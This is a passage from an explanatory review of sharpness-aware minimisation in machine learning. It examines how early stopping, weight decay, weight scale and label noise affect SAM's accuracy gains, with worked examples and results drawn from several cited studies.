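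Overfitting by the base optimiser can make the gain grow with network size. When Shin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on deliberately wrong labels, SGD overfitted more as the network grew and SAM did not, so the gain kept rising. Overfitting alone therefore can't be what stops the gain from growing. Whether it grows depends on how much more overfitting worsens for SAM than for the base optimiser as the network gets larger.

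### A case where the gain does vanish

Early stopping can also be necessary to see a gain from SAM. This happens when SAM and the base optimiser reach the same final weights by different paths.

Here is an invented example with two weights, which both start at zero. The training loss is

½(10(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²)

and is lowest at (1, 1). Suppose that w₁ picks up a real pattern in the data and w₂ picks up an accident of the training set, so that the right value for w₂ is zero. The test loss is then

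½(10(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²)

A good time to stop training is when w₁ is close to 1 and w₂ has not moved far. Plain gradient descent learns w₁ ten times as fast as w₂, because the curvature is ten times as high. Unnormalised SAM multiplies each gradient by 1 + ρa, where a is the curvature in that direction. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2 for w₁ and 1.1 for w₂, so SAM learns w₁ about 18 times as fast as w₂. By the time w₁ is close to 1, SAM has therefore learned less of the accident than plain gradient descent has.

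With very small steps, the two methods compare as follows:

| | w₂ at the best moment | Lowest test loss | Test loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.27 | 0.046 | 0.50 |
| SAM | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

SAM's lowest test loss is less than half that of gradient descent, but both methods end at (1, 1), where SAM has no advantage. Comparing only the final weights would therefore miss the earlier gain.

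The example depends on the training loss having a single minimum. Overparameterised networks have many, so SAM and the base optimiser usually reach different solutions and a gain can last to the end of training, as it did for the tagger. The example also depends on the real pattern lying in the sharply curved direction. If w₁ had been the accidental pattern and w₂ the real one, SAM's best test result during training would have been worse than gradient descent's.

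*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) gives evidence from real networks that the stopping point matters. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy peaked in the middle of training, and SAM's best test accuracy was 17% higher than SGD's. The improvement was largest for a version of SAM that computes a separate weight perturbation for each training example.

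Baek and colleagues argue that, in this setting, the gain should be explained by what SAM learns early in training rather than by the sharpness of the final solution. They point out that the best test accuracy can change even when the training loss has a unique minimum, as in the two-weight example.

Their comparison uses each method's best test accuracy, so it amounts to ideal early stopping, with the stopping point chosen on the test images. Its training data also has far more wrong labels than an ordinary dataset. The peak is usually less pronounced with correct labels, and a 17% difference at the peak is a poor guide to the gain on clean CIFAR-10, where SAM typically adds around half a point to one point.

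### Is regularisation necessary for the growth?

In the published abstract, Shin and colleagues write that "sufficient regularization is necessary". They mean that it is necessary for the gain to grow with model size, not for SAM to give any gain at all. The 2023 text describes the tests as showing no clear benefit of overparameterisation for SAM, meaning that adding weights did not clearly help. SAM could still be well ahead of the base optimiser at every size.

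Even the claim about growth is too strong if it covers every task. Four of the eight tasks in the main experiment used little or no weight decay, and the gain tended to grow on all eight. Synthetic regression, molecules and Breakout used none, and the sentiment task used 0.000003. At the sentiment task's learning rate of 0.1, that shrinks the weights by 0.00003% per step, while the weight decay in the CIFAR-10 recipe would shrink them by 0.005%.

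Early stopping may have substituted for weight decay in the sentiment task, where Shin and colleagues reported the best validation score from the run. They don't mention doing this for the regression, molecule or Breakout tasks.

Regression is the most interesting of these three tasks because it seems prone to overfitting. The researchers built a random network with 200 hidden neurons, fed it random inputs of 100 numbers each, and added random noise to its outputs. They then trained other networks on 20,400 examples to reproduce the noisy outputs. The largest had about 100,000 weights, nearly five per example, so it had ample capacity to fit the noise.

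SAM's advantage in loss still increased with the number of weights, on a scale from 0.04 to 0.08. The networks may not have trained long enough to fit much of the noise, or SGD may have fitted it faster than SAM as the networks grew. Either way, the gain can grow in a small network without weight decay or any stated stopping rule.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the gain grew with model size when weight decay was on and stopped growing when it was off. On the Ancient Greek task, the gain grew when the score came from the best check during training and stopped growing otherwise. The tagger for this task had a weight decay of 0.1 in both cases, so weight decay alone was not enough to keep the gain growing there.

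### How much weight can the three tests bear?

Each test used one dataset and one kind of network. Shin and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, which is few for differences of a few tenths of a point. With five runs per condition, Foret and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals of up to 0.1 points on their CIFAR-10 error rates. If the scatter between runs is similar, three runs would give an interval about twice as wide, or roughly 0.2 points.

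Each gain is the difference between two such averages, and the growth from one size to another is the difference between two gains, so the combined uncertainty in the growth is about 0.4 points. An increase like the one with weight decay, from 0.3 points to 1.0 or more, would still be clear, but an increase of 0.2 points would not. The ResNet-18's gain without weight decay could therefore be rising slightly and still look flat.

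The researchers also chose the stopping point on the same validation data that they used for scoring. The best of 75 checks is partly due to luck, so early stopping makes both models look a little better than they are. Choosing ρ inflates SAM's score further. For the tagger they tried seven values of ρ, so SAM's score is the best of about 525 checks, compared with 75 for AdamW.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the accuracy curves were flat, that ρ made no difference, and that the checks differed only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points:

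| Scoring | Luck in AdamW's score | Luck in SAM's score | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the checks | 0.48 points | 0.61 points | 0.13 points |
| Final accuracy only | 0 points | 0.27 points | 0.27 points |

The second row assumes that the researchers picked the best ρ again using the final accuracies. Selection would then favour SAM both with and without early stopping, and slightly more without it. The effect is about 0.1 to 0.3 points, far too small to explain the growth in SAM's lead from about one point to nearly four. But it is large enough to matter for the smallest taggers, whose gain with early stopping was almost zero.

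None of the tests took a recipe with both weight decay and early stopping and removed both. The ResNet-18 recipe apparently scores the network at the end of training rather than stopping early, so removing weight decay leaves it with neither. Nobody knows whether early stopping would have restored the growth in the gain. Stronger weight decay might have reduced the tagger's overfitting enough for its gain to grow again, but this is also unknown.

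Filling these gaps would take little work. Each recipe could be tested with and without weight decay and early stopping, in all four combinations. Versions that differ only in early stopping could share the same training runs. ρ would need to be tuned separately for each combination, because its best value can change with the recipe.

### Results from other studies

No one seems to have published a replication of the three tests. Other studies have varied the amount of regularisation at a fixed network size, which can show whether the gain disappears but not whether it grows.

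Most of these studies found that SAM improved accuracy more when there was less regularisation. The closest parallel to the tagging test is the ResNet-101 that Foret and colleagues trained on ImageNet, where SAM's lead over SGD more than doubled when training continued past SGD's peak accuracy.

Leaving out strong augmentation has a similar effect, as it did for Chen and colleagues' ViT-B/16. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, SAM raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points without regularisation and by 2.2 points with augmentation.

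The 7.4-point gain also shows that SAM can help a great deal without weight decay. But those networks were far from well tuned, reaching only 72.0% without SAM, while a standard ResNet-18 with a full training recipe gets about 96%. They therefore had much more room for improvement.

The ResNet-18 test by Shin and colleagues does not fit this pattern. Without weight decay, SAM's largest gain fell from at least 1.0 point to about 0.8. If weight decay were interchangeable with augmentation, removing it should have left more errors for SAM to correct and increased the gain. The smaller gain suggests that SAM depends on some effect of weight decay that it can't produce itself.

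## Why might SAM depend on weight decay?

SAM moves the weights a fixed distance ρ at every step. Without weight decay the weights tend to keep growing, so ρ becomes smaller relative to them. This probably partly explains why removing weight decay seems to have reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy more with SAM than with SGD, but the evidence is indirect. The theory behind SAM also contains a term for the size of the weights, but it is too loose to prove that SAM needs weight decay.

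### The second half of the bound

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with an upper limit on the loss on new data, which holds with high probability over the choice of training set:

test loss ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

SAM lowers the first term, which is the highest training loss near w. The second term grows as the weights get larger relative to ρ, because h is an increasing function.

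The second term comes from comparing two clouds of random networks. The proof fixes one cloud before training, centred on zero. The other is centred on the trained weights w, and ρ sets its width. The further apart the clouds are, the more the training data has shaped the network, and the larger the possible gap between training loss and test loss. The distance between the centres is ‖w‖, and dividing by ρ gives it in cloud widths.

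Foret and colleagues then replaced h with λ‖w‖², the usual weight decay penalty, because the exact form of h depends heavily on details of the proof. SAM without weight decay therefore minimises only the first term of the bound. In Shin and colleagues' runs without weight decay, the objective had no term to keep h small.

This is suggestive, but the bound is far too loose to settle the matter. With k weights and n training examples, leaving out smaller terms,

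h ≈ √(k · log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) / n)

For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, 50,000 training images and ρ = 0.1, h is about 45 when the weight norm ‖w‖ is 10 and about 52 when it is 40. The proof assumes a loss of at most 1, so neither value gives a useful limit on the test loss. For h to be below 1, ‖w‖ would have to be under 0.007.

The bound also holds for any weights, whether SGD or SAM found them, so it doesn't explain why SAM should need weight decay more than SGD does. The argument works for any first cloud that doesn't depend on the training data, including one centred on the random starting weights instead of zero. The second term would then grow with the distance between the starting and trained weights, and ordinary weight decay would no longer be the matching penalty.

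Two further gaps separate the theorem from the method. First, the theorem assumes that adding random noise to the weights doesn't lower the test loss. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, but not for every w. Second, doubling ρ has the same effect on the second term of the bound as halving the weights, but it doesn't change the weight decay penalty λ‖w‖², which doesn't contain ρ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also objected that the bound ranks the versions of SAM in the wrong order.

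Foret and colleagues' experiments can't fill these gaps, because their published recipes for training from scratch and for fine-tuning use weight decay between 0.00001 and 0.001.

### Large weights make the loss look flat

With cross-entropy, a classifier can flatten its loss without changing a single predicted label. Consider two classes. The margin m is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one, and the loss is

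log(1 + e^(−m))

The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin m is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. As the network becomes more certain of the correct class, p approaches 1 and the curvature approaches zero.

In a linear classifier, multiplying all the weights by five multiplies every margin by five, so a margin of 2 becomes 10, but the predicted labels stay the same. The last column below gives the largest possible increase in the loss on one example when the weights move by ρ = 0.1, for an input of length 1. It uses a formula from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in which the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ρ times the length of the input.

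| Margin | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Curvature | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.00070 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.0000048 |

The sharpness falls by a factor of about 2,600 as the margin grows from 2 to 10. SAM minimises the loss plus this sharpness, so larger weights lower both terms. In a deep network, larger weights also make the scores more sensitive to weight changes. But this sensitivity grows only as a power of the weight scale, while the curvature shrinks exponentially, so the loss eventually flattens anyway.

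In the linear case, SAM's update also becomes like SGD's as the margins grow. When an example's margin m is large, the slope of the loss is about e^(−m). SAM computes the slope at a margin smaller by 0.1, where it is about 10.5% larger. If all inputs have the same length, this increase is the same for every well-fitted example, so SAM with a separate perturbation for each example behaves like SGD with a slightly higher learning rate. Weight decay delays this by keeping the margins smaller.

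The formulas are exact for a linear classifier. That the same mechanism limited SAM in the ResNet-18 is an inference, because the plots from that test show accuracy but not margins or weight norms. Other tasks in the same study give mixed support. In the synthetic regression task, the gain from SAM grew with model size without weight decay. This fits the explanation, because scaling up a regression network's output changes its predictions. The gain also grew without weight decay in the molecule task, which fits less well because that task is a two-class problem.

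### Normalisation layers and the relative size of ρ

Most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer doubles the signal, but the layer cancels the change. Multiplying these weights by any positive c therefore leaves the loss the same, so L(cw) = L(w).

The size of the weights still affects training, even when rescaling them doesn't change the network's output. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) show in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that if this is true of all the weights together, the gradient scales as 1/‖w‖ and the Hessian as 1/‖w‖². Rescaling the weights to increase their norm from 10 to 40 therefore reduces the curvature by a factor of 16, although the network computes the same function.

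A fixed ρ loses its effect in the same way. A perturbation of 0.1 is 1% of a weight norm of 10 but only 0.25% of a norm of 40. Near a minimum with curvature a, the loss rises by about ½aρ², so the rise that SAM reacts to also falls by a factor of 16 when the norm grows from 10 to 40.

Without weight decay, the norm can only increase under SGD. The loss doesn't change along the direction of w, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w, and a step at right angles to a vector makes it longer:

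‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

SAM probably makes the weights grow faster still. Its gradient g comes from the point w + ε, so g is perpendicular to w + ε instead of w. Working through the same sum gives

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + 2η(g·ε) + η²‖g‖²

The extra term is positive whenever the loss is still rising along ε at the shifted point, as it usually is. If η and ρ are both 0.1, and the gradients at w and w + ε both have length 1 and point the same way, SGD adds 0.01 to the squared norm of the weights at each step and SAM adds 0.03. SAM's perturbation would therefore shrink relative to the weights faster than it would if the weights were trained with SGD. This algebra assumes a fully scale-invariant loss, so it doesn't apply to some weights in a real ResNet, such as those in its last layer.

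Weight growth also lets SAM meet its limit on curvature without changing the network's predictions. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, unnormalised SAM can settle only where the curvature is at most 10, while SGD can settle at up to 20. If a network is at a minimum with curvature 20 and its weights grow by 41%, the curvature halves to 10 and SAM can stay there. Weight decay shrinks the weights again, which raises the curvature, so SAM has to move to a minimum that is flatter at the same weight norm.

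To measure flatness without this loophole, Lyu and colleagues use spherical sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after rescaling the weights to length 1. They found that plain gradient descent lowers spherical sharpness when the network has both normalisation layers and weight decay. Close to a minimum the gradient is small, so weight decay shrinks the weights. As the weights shrink, each step becomes larger relative to them, until the steps are too large for the weights to settle. The weights then oscillate and drift along the set of minima towards flatter ones.

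A VGG-11 trained this way on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at each step, fitted all its training images after about 680 steps. Training continued for about 47,000 steps. Spherical sharpness kept falling, and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and accuracy rose further, to 84.3%. Removing either the normalisation or the weight decay made the effect disappear.

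This result confirms that weight decay and normalisation together determine whether training reaches flatter minima. It also means that removing weight decay removes one source of flatness from the base optimiser, which should leave more for SAM to add. But on ResNet-18, SAM's gain was smaller without weight decay. If the scale explanation is right, the loss of SAM's own effect must have outweighed the extra room for improvement.

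### Adaptive SAM

Adaptive SAM makes the perturbation proportional to the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, replaced SAM's ball of radius ρ with a stretched region in which large weights can move further than small ones. In the version that treats each weight separately, the perturbation of weight i is

εᵢ = ρwᵢ²gᵢ / √Σ(wⱼgⱼ)²

where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight.

For example, take a loss that depends only on the product of two weights. The points (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) give the same predictions. If the gradient is (1, 1) at the first point, it is (1/3, 3) at the second. With ρ = 0.1, the two methods change the weights by these percentages:

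| Starting weights | SAM, first weight | SAM, second weight | Adaptive SAM, first weight | Adaptive SAM, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| (3, 1/3) | 0.4% | 30% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Adaptive SAM's perturbation also grows in proportion to the weights when they all grow by the same factor. If their norm quadruples, it perturbs them four times as far.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, dropout rates and strengths of weight decay, then compared the networks' ranking by sharpness with their ranking by generalisation gap, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636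 for adaptive sharpness.

The contrast between ordinary and adaptive sharpness was clearest when only weight decay varied, with correlations of −0.297 and 0.534 respectively. By the ordinary measure, networks that looked flatter tended to generalise worse, as one would expect if weaker weight decay leaves larger weights that only look flat. This is the most direct evidence for the scale explanation, although it comes from trained networks and does not show what SAM does during training. For dropout, adaptive sharpness did slightly worse than ordinary sharpness, at −0.092 against 0.102.

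Adaptive SAM adds little accuracy over SAM when weight decay is on. In *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, Müller, Vlaar and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and got 80.71% with SGD, 83.11% with SAM and 83.67% with the original adaptive SAM. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SAM and adaptive SAM both reached 77.65%, compared with 77.03% for SGD. A better test of the scale explanation would use adaptive SAM without weight decay at several network widths. If SAM's gain stopped growing with width because ρ's effect shrank, adaptive SAM's gain should keep growing.

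Adaptive sharpness would solve only part of the problem. It still falls when a classifier becomes more confident, and Kwon and colleagues' bound for their method still has a term that grows with ‖w‖².

Choosing ρ by the size of the perturbation is also difficult because that size depends on which weights are averaged. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) study networks that lose most of their connections during training. They argue that a fixed ρ gets weaker as connections disappear, so they multiply it by 1/√(1 − s), where s is the share removed. At 90% sparsity, this makes ρ about 3.2 times as large. They average the perturbation over all the original weights, counting the removed ones as zero. Shin and colleagues average over only the remaining weights, and by that measure a fixed ρ gets stronger as connections disappear. The two rules give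 opposite advice for the same network, so neither average can be enough on its own to choose ρ.

### What weight decay does in modern training

D'Angelo and colleagues found that networks with the same final weight norm and training loss can have different test errors, which is evidence against the bound's suggestion that the size of the final weights is what matters. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with the same weight decay but different learning rates, and lowered all the learning rates to 0.001 after the first 250 epochs. The networks with the lowest test errors had started with large learning rates.

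One study proposes that weight decay works by keeping SGD noisy. Without it, the training loss heads towards zero as the weights grow, and both the gradient from each example and the random differences between batches shrink. With weight decay and a large learning rate, the loss levels off above zero and the noise persists. This noise pushes the network towards weights where small changes have less effect on its outputs for the training examples. When the study varied the learning rate η and weight decay λ together on Tiny-ImageNet, settings with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors.

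When a network trained with squared loss fits its data exactly, this reaction to weight changes equals the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant. Weight decay can therefore help SGD find flatter solutions even in networks without normalisation layers. D'Angelo and colleagues present the general mechanism as a conjecture backed by experiments and list the lack of new theorems as a limitation.

A similar argument might apply to SAM. For small ρ, the gradient at w + ε differs from the gradient at w by roughly the Hessian times ε, and in a very confident classifier the Hessian is close to zero. If weight decay keeps the loss from vanishing, it also keeps some curvature for SAM to act on. This is an inference, because the conjecture is about noise in SGD, not SAM.

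Weight decay has a different effect in language models that see each piece of text only once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found almost no gap between its loss on training text and on new text, even without weight decay. But weight decay still lowered the final training loss. In high-precision arithmetic, they got the same loss curve without weight decay by adjusting the learning rate to compensate. With a lower-precision number format and a higher learning rate, training without weight decay diverged. An explanation of why SAM needs weight decay in a ResNet-18 may therefore not apply to these models.

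### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

Müller and colleagues tested weight decay and SAM together, but to answer a slightly different question. Their method, SAM-ON, perturbs only the normalisation layers' trained numbers, γ and β, in the ascent step, then updates all the weights. After rescaling a signal, a normalisation layer multiplies it by γ and adds β. These numbers usually make up about 0.1% of a network's weights.

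SAM-ON reached 84.19% with the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, 1.1 points more than ordinary SAM. Perturbing an equally small random selection of weights gave only 80.97%, about the same as SGD.

Training with SAM-ON also produced larger values of γ. These need not change the network's predictions, since later layers can cancel them, but weight decay penalises large values. Some recipes also exempt normalisation layers from weight decay. Müller and colleagues therefore checked whether SAM-ON's advantage came from an interaction with weight decay. They trained the WideResNet with weight decay on all the weights, on all except the normalisation layers, and on none. SAM-ON beat ordinary SAM in all three cases.

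They also tried to get the same benefit with ordinary regularisation, by training with SGD and applying dropout only to the normalisation layers, but this did not match SAM-ON.

These ablations compare two versions of SAM, so they show that SAM-ON's lead over SAM doesn't depend on weight decay, but they don't show how much of SAM's lead over SGD depends on it. They also weaken any explanation based entirely on flatness. On one measure of adaptive sharpness, the WideResNet scored 0.071 with SGD, 0.048 with SAM and 0.090 with SAM-ON, so the most accurate network was also the sharpest. If SAM can help without flattening the network, weight decay may also help SAM in a way that has little to do with flatness.

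### Can stronger weight decay replace SAM?

Stronger weight decay does not seem to make SAM unnecessary, even though weight decay can lower sharpness by itself. In the weight decay comparison by Shin and colleagues, SGD never overtook SAM, and stronger weight decay made SGD less accurate in the larger networks.

That experiment is a fairly good answer for one network and one dataset, but it has a possible weakness. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay and the learning rate act through their product. If the learning rate stayed the same while weight decay went up, that product may have been too large for the larger networks. Foret and colleagues avoided this problem in their CIFAR experiments by tuning the two together for SGD first, and SAM still improved the results.

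SAM doesn't replace weight decay either, at least for the ResNet-18, whose gain from SAM stopped growing with model size when weight decay was off. The scale explanation fits that case better than the part-of-speech tagger, whose gain also stopped growing once Shin and colleagues dropped early stopping, even though they kept weight decay at 0.1 throughout. The tagger's result must have some other cause.

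To isolate the effect of scale, one could train the ResNet-18 without weight decay but rescale the weights that feed into normalisation layers to a fixed length after every step. The rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, and it keeps ρ at a constant fraction of those weights' length. If the SAM gain then grew with network size again, the growth of the weights would be the likely reason it doesn't without weight decay or rescaling. If the gain stayed flat, weight decay must be helping SAM in some other way, perhaps by limiting the confidence of the last layer.

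## Does SAM stop a network from memorising its training data?

SAM slows memorisation and makes it less harmful, but doesn't prevent it. A network memorises when it fits details of individual training examples, such as a wrong label, instead of patterns that apply to new data. Networks trained with SAM can still fit every training example, but their test accuracy falls less when training is very long or many labels are wrong. With wrong labels, SAM's test accuracy can be more than 50 percentage points higher than SGD's. Some of this advantage is temporary, so it can depend on stopping training early enough. Researchers disagree about whether SAM's benefit comes from its use early in training or at the end.

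### Very long training runs

Foret and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 for 1,800 epochs as well as the usual 200. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, the longer schedule raised SGD's error from 18.8% to 19.1% and lowered SAM's from 16.5% to 16.3%. The gap widened more with stronger augmentation:

| Augmentation | SGD error, 1,800 epochs | Change from 200 epochs | SAM error, 1,800 epochs | Change from 200 epochs | Gain, 200 epochs | Gain, 1,800 epochs |
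|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 19.1% | +0.3 | 16.3% | −0.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Cutout | 17.4% | +0.5 | 14.0% | −0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| AutoAugment | 16.1% | +0.3 | 12.8% | −0.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.1 to 0.2 points, so the changes with basic augmentation are close to the noise. SGD overfitted only slightly in these runs. With cutout and AutoAugment, most of the extra gain came from SAM, which kept improving when SGD did not. The pattern was the same but smaller on CIFAR-10, where SGD's error changed by at most 0.1 points and SAM's fell by 0.2 to 0.5.

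SGD's overfitting is easier to see on ImageNet. The clearest case was ResNet-101, whose error rose with SGD but fell with SAM between 200 and 400 epochs. For ResNet-152, SGD's error rose by 0.6 points while SAM's fell by 0.1. For ResNet-50, SGD's error stayed at 22.3% while SAM's fell by 0.5 points. SGD overfitted even though these runs used the usual safeguards of weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label.

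With SAM, doubling ResNet-152's training from 100 to 200 epochs cut its error by 0.7 points, but doubling it again to 400 cut the error by only 0.1. These runs don't show whether the error with SAM would also have risen eventually. The results for the part-of-speech tagger suggest that it could, since SAM overfitted less than AdamW there but its gain still stopped growing with size.

### Wrong labels

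Training on deliberately wrong labels is a harder test, because a network that memorises them gets new examples wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs. They also tried SGD with mixup, an augmentation that blends images.

| Wrong labels | SGD accuracy | Mixup accuracy | SAM accuracy | SAM's gain over SGD | SAM's gain over mixup |
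|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 24.6 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 42.3 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 51.7 | 7.7 |

A network can still learn when 80% of its labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Each wrong label then goes to about 9% of the images of a given class, and the correct label to 20%. The correct label remains the most common one, so a network that learns the general pattern and ignores the exceptions does well.

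Much of SAM's 51.7-point gain over plain SGD reflects how much accuracy SGD loses as label noise increases. From the lowest noise level to the highest, SGD lost 58.6 points and SAM lost 17.2. SAM's gain over mixup, which adds almost no computation, is 2 to 8 points. SAM came close to MentorMix, a more complicated method designed for wrong labels, which reached 81.0% at the highest noise level. Training a second network from scratch on the first SAM network's predicted labels brought SAM to 79.9%.

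SAM's gain also depends on the size of the network. When Shin and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, the gain at their highest noise level rose from 5 points for small networks to nearly 50 for large ones. A small network can't memorise many wrong labels, so SAM has little memorisation to prevent. Larger networks memorised more of them when trained with SGD, but not when trained with SAM.

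The growth with size may depend on when the researchers measure accuracy. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek and colleagues recorded each network's best test accuracy during training. They trained ResNet-18s at a quarter, half and all of the standard width with 30% wrong labels, and accuracy rose with width under both SGD and SAM. A wide network trained with SGD probably learns the correct labels well at first and loses accuracy later. If the scores of Shin and colleagues come from the end of training, as they seem to for this network, part of their nearly 50-point gain comes from the accuracy SGD lost after its peak.

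SAM's benefit under label noise also does not require an overparameterised network. Baek and colleagues trained linear classifiers on inputs of 1,000 numbers each, and SAM raised the best test accuracy even when the classifiers had too few weights to fit all the training examples.

### Why accuracy peaks early

Correctly labelled examples of a class share features, so early in training their gradients mostly push the weights in the same direction. The gradients of wrongly labelled examples point in scattered directions and largely cancel out. The network therefore fits the correct labels first. As the loss on those examples shrinks, so do their gradients, until the wrongly labelled examples contribute most of the total gradient. The network then starts to memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy falls.

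SAM raises peak test accuracy because the network fits more of the correct labels before it starts fitting the wrong ones. In the experiments of Baek and colleagues, the gap between training accuracy on correct and on wrong labels closely tracked test accuracy in the earlier epochs. But the 17-point gain occurs at that peak, long before the loss converges, so a practitioner needs early stopping to get it, ideally with a correctly labelled validation set.

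SAM's protection seems to last longer in the results of Foret and colleagues. With 80% of labels wrong, SGD reached 26.2% accuracy, about what it would give after memorising the wrong labels. This suggests that Foret and colleagues measured accuracy late in training, when SAM was still at 77.9%. Baek and colleagues may have seen a different result because they used no random changes to the images and kept the learning rate constant. A network can memorise an image more easily if it looks the same in every epoch. How long SAM's protection lasts probably depends on the other regularisation used.

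On Flowers102, a small collection of flower photographs, with 20% of the labels wrong, neither SAM's nor SGD's test accuracy dropped once the networks started to overfit. Baek and colleagues link this exception to the small amount of training data.

### Reweighting examples or changing the Jacobian?

To find out how SAM raises the peak, Baek and colleagues split the gradient into two factors. Take a classifier with two classes, where t is the given label (+1 or −1) and f is the network's output, whose sign gives the prediction. The push that one example exerts on the weights is

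−∇ℓ = t · q · ∇f

Here q is the probability the network gives to the class that disagrees with the label. It determines how much the example counts in the update, and is near 0 for an example the network has fitted and near 1 for one it gets badly wrong. The Jacobian ∇f describes how the output changes with each weight, so it sets the direction of the example's contribution to the update. SAM computes the gradient at w + ε, which changes both q and ∇f.

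In a linear classifier, the output is the dot product of w and the input x, and the Jacobian is x itself wherever the weights are. Any benefit from SAM must then come from q. With a separate perturbation for each example, SAM lowers the margin t·f by ρ‖x‖ before it computes q. This matters far more for well-fitted examples than for badly fitted ones. For instance, if ρ‖x‖ is 1:

| Example | Margin | q with SGD | q with SAM | Increase |
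|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, already fitted | 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.5 times |
| Wrong label, not yet fitted | −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 times |

The wrongly labelled example has about 20 times as much influence on the weight updates as the correctly labelled one with SGD, but about 8 times as much with SAM, so the correct labels keep their influence for longer.

Baek and colleagues tested SAM without weight decay on artificial data with 500 training examples, 40% of them wrongly labelled. The best test accuracy rose steadily as they increased ρ from 0 to 0.18. In the limit of very large ρ, every example counts equally, and each step adds the average of the inputs multiplied by their labels. Least-squares regression with a very strong penalty on squared weights gives the same direction, so in this simple model SAM and weight decay have much the same effect.

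Using a single perturbation for the whole training set barely helped the linear classifier unless ρ was very large. With a large ρ, training ended at a point with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy, which is further evidence that flatness at the end of training doesn't explain SAM's gain under label noise.

Deep networks behave differently. Baek and colleagues built two hybrid methods, one that perturbs the weights only when computing q and one that perturbs them only when computing the Jacobian. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation so that each example could have its own perturbation.

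| Method | Best test accuracy | Gain over SGD |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% | |
| SAM's change to q only | 54.13% | 1.65 |
| SAM's change to the Jacobian only | 69.17% | 16.69 |
| Full SAM, one perturbation per example | 69.47% | 16.99 |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8% | 8.3 |

The Jacobian accounts for nearly the whole gain. In the ResNet-18, as in the linear model, SAM does raise q more for correct labels than for wrong ones, but removing this effect reduced the gain by only 0.3 points. The same held for two-layer networks with and without ReLU. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier attributed SAM's robustness in neural networks to the reweighting. The hybrid experiment is strong evidence against that, at least at ρ = 0.01, the value that worked best for full SAM. With a larger ρ, the reweighting would be stronger and might matter more.

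### What the Jacobian change does

A two-layer network without ReLUs shows what the change to the Jacobian amounts to. Its first layer computes activations z = Wx and its second layer computes the output f = v·z. The Jacobian is vxᵀ for the first layer's weights W and z for the second layer's weights v. SAM's uphill step lowers the margin, so it moves v to

v − (ρt/J)z

where J is the length of the whole Jacobian. Putting this shifted v into the update for W gives

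q(tv − (ρ/J)z)xᵀ

The first term is the ordinary SGD update. The second is the term that a penalty on ½‖z‖² would add, so it shrinks the activations. Similarly, the update for v gains a term proportional to −v, which is weight decay on the last layer.

This hidden penalty has a factor q that ordinary weight decay lacks. The factor is useful because it makes the penalty strongest for examples the network gets wrong and almost zero for those it has fitted.

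Baek and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps by keeping the network's outputs small. The loss on correctly labelled examples then stays noticeable even after the network classifies them correctly, and the loss on wrongly labelled ones can't become very large. In the ResNet-18, SAM reduced the size of the last activations and the last layer's weights.

But this can be only part of the explanation. Adding the two penalties to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain with wrong labels. With correct labels, SAM beat SGD by about 8 points in the same bare recipe, while the penalties added only 1 point, and that gain shrank as training went on. SAM evidently also changes a deep network's Jacobian in useful ways that the two-layer calculation doesn't capture.

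### A proof that SAM suppresses noise early

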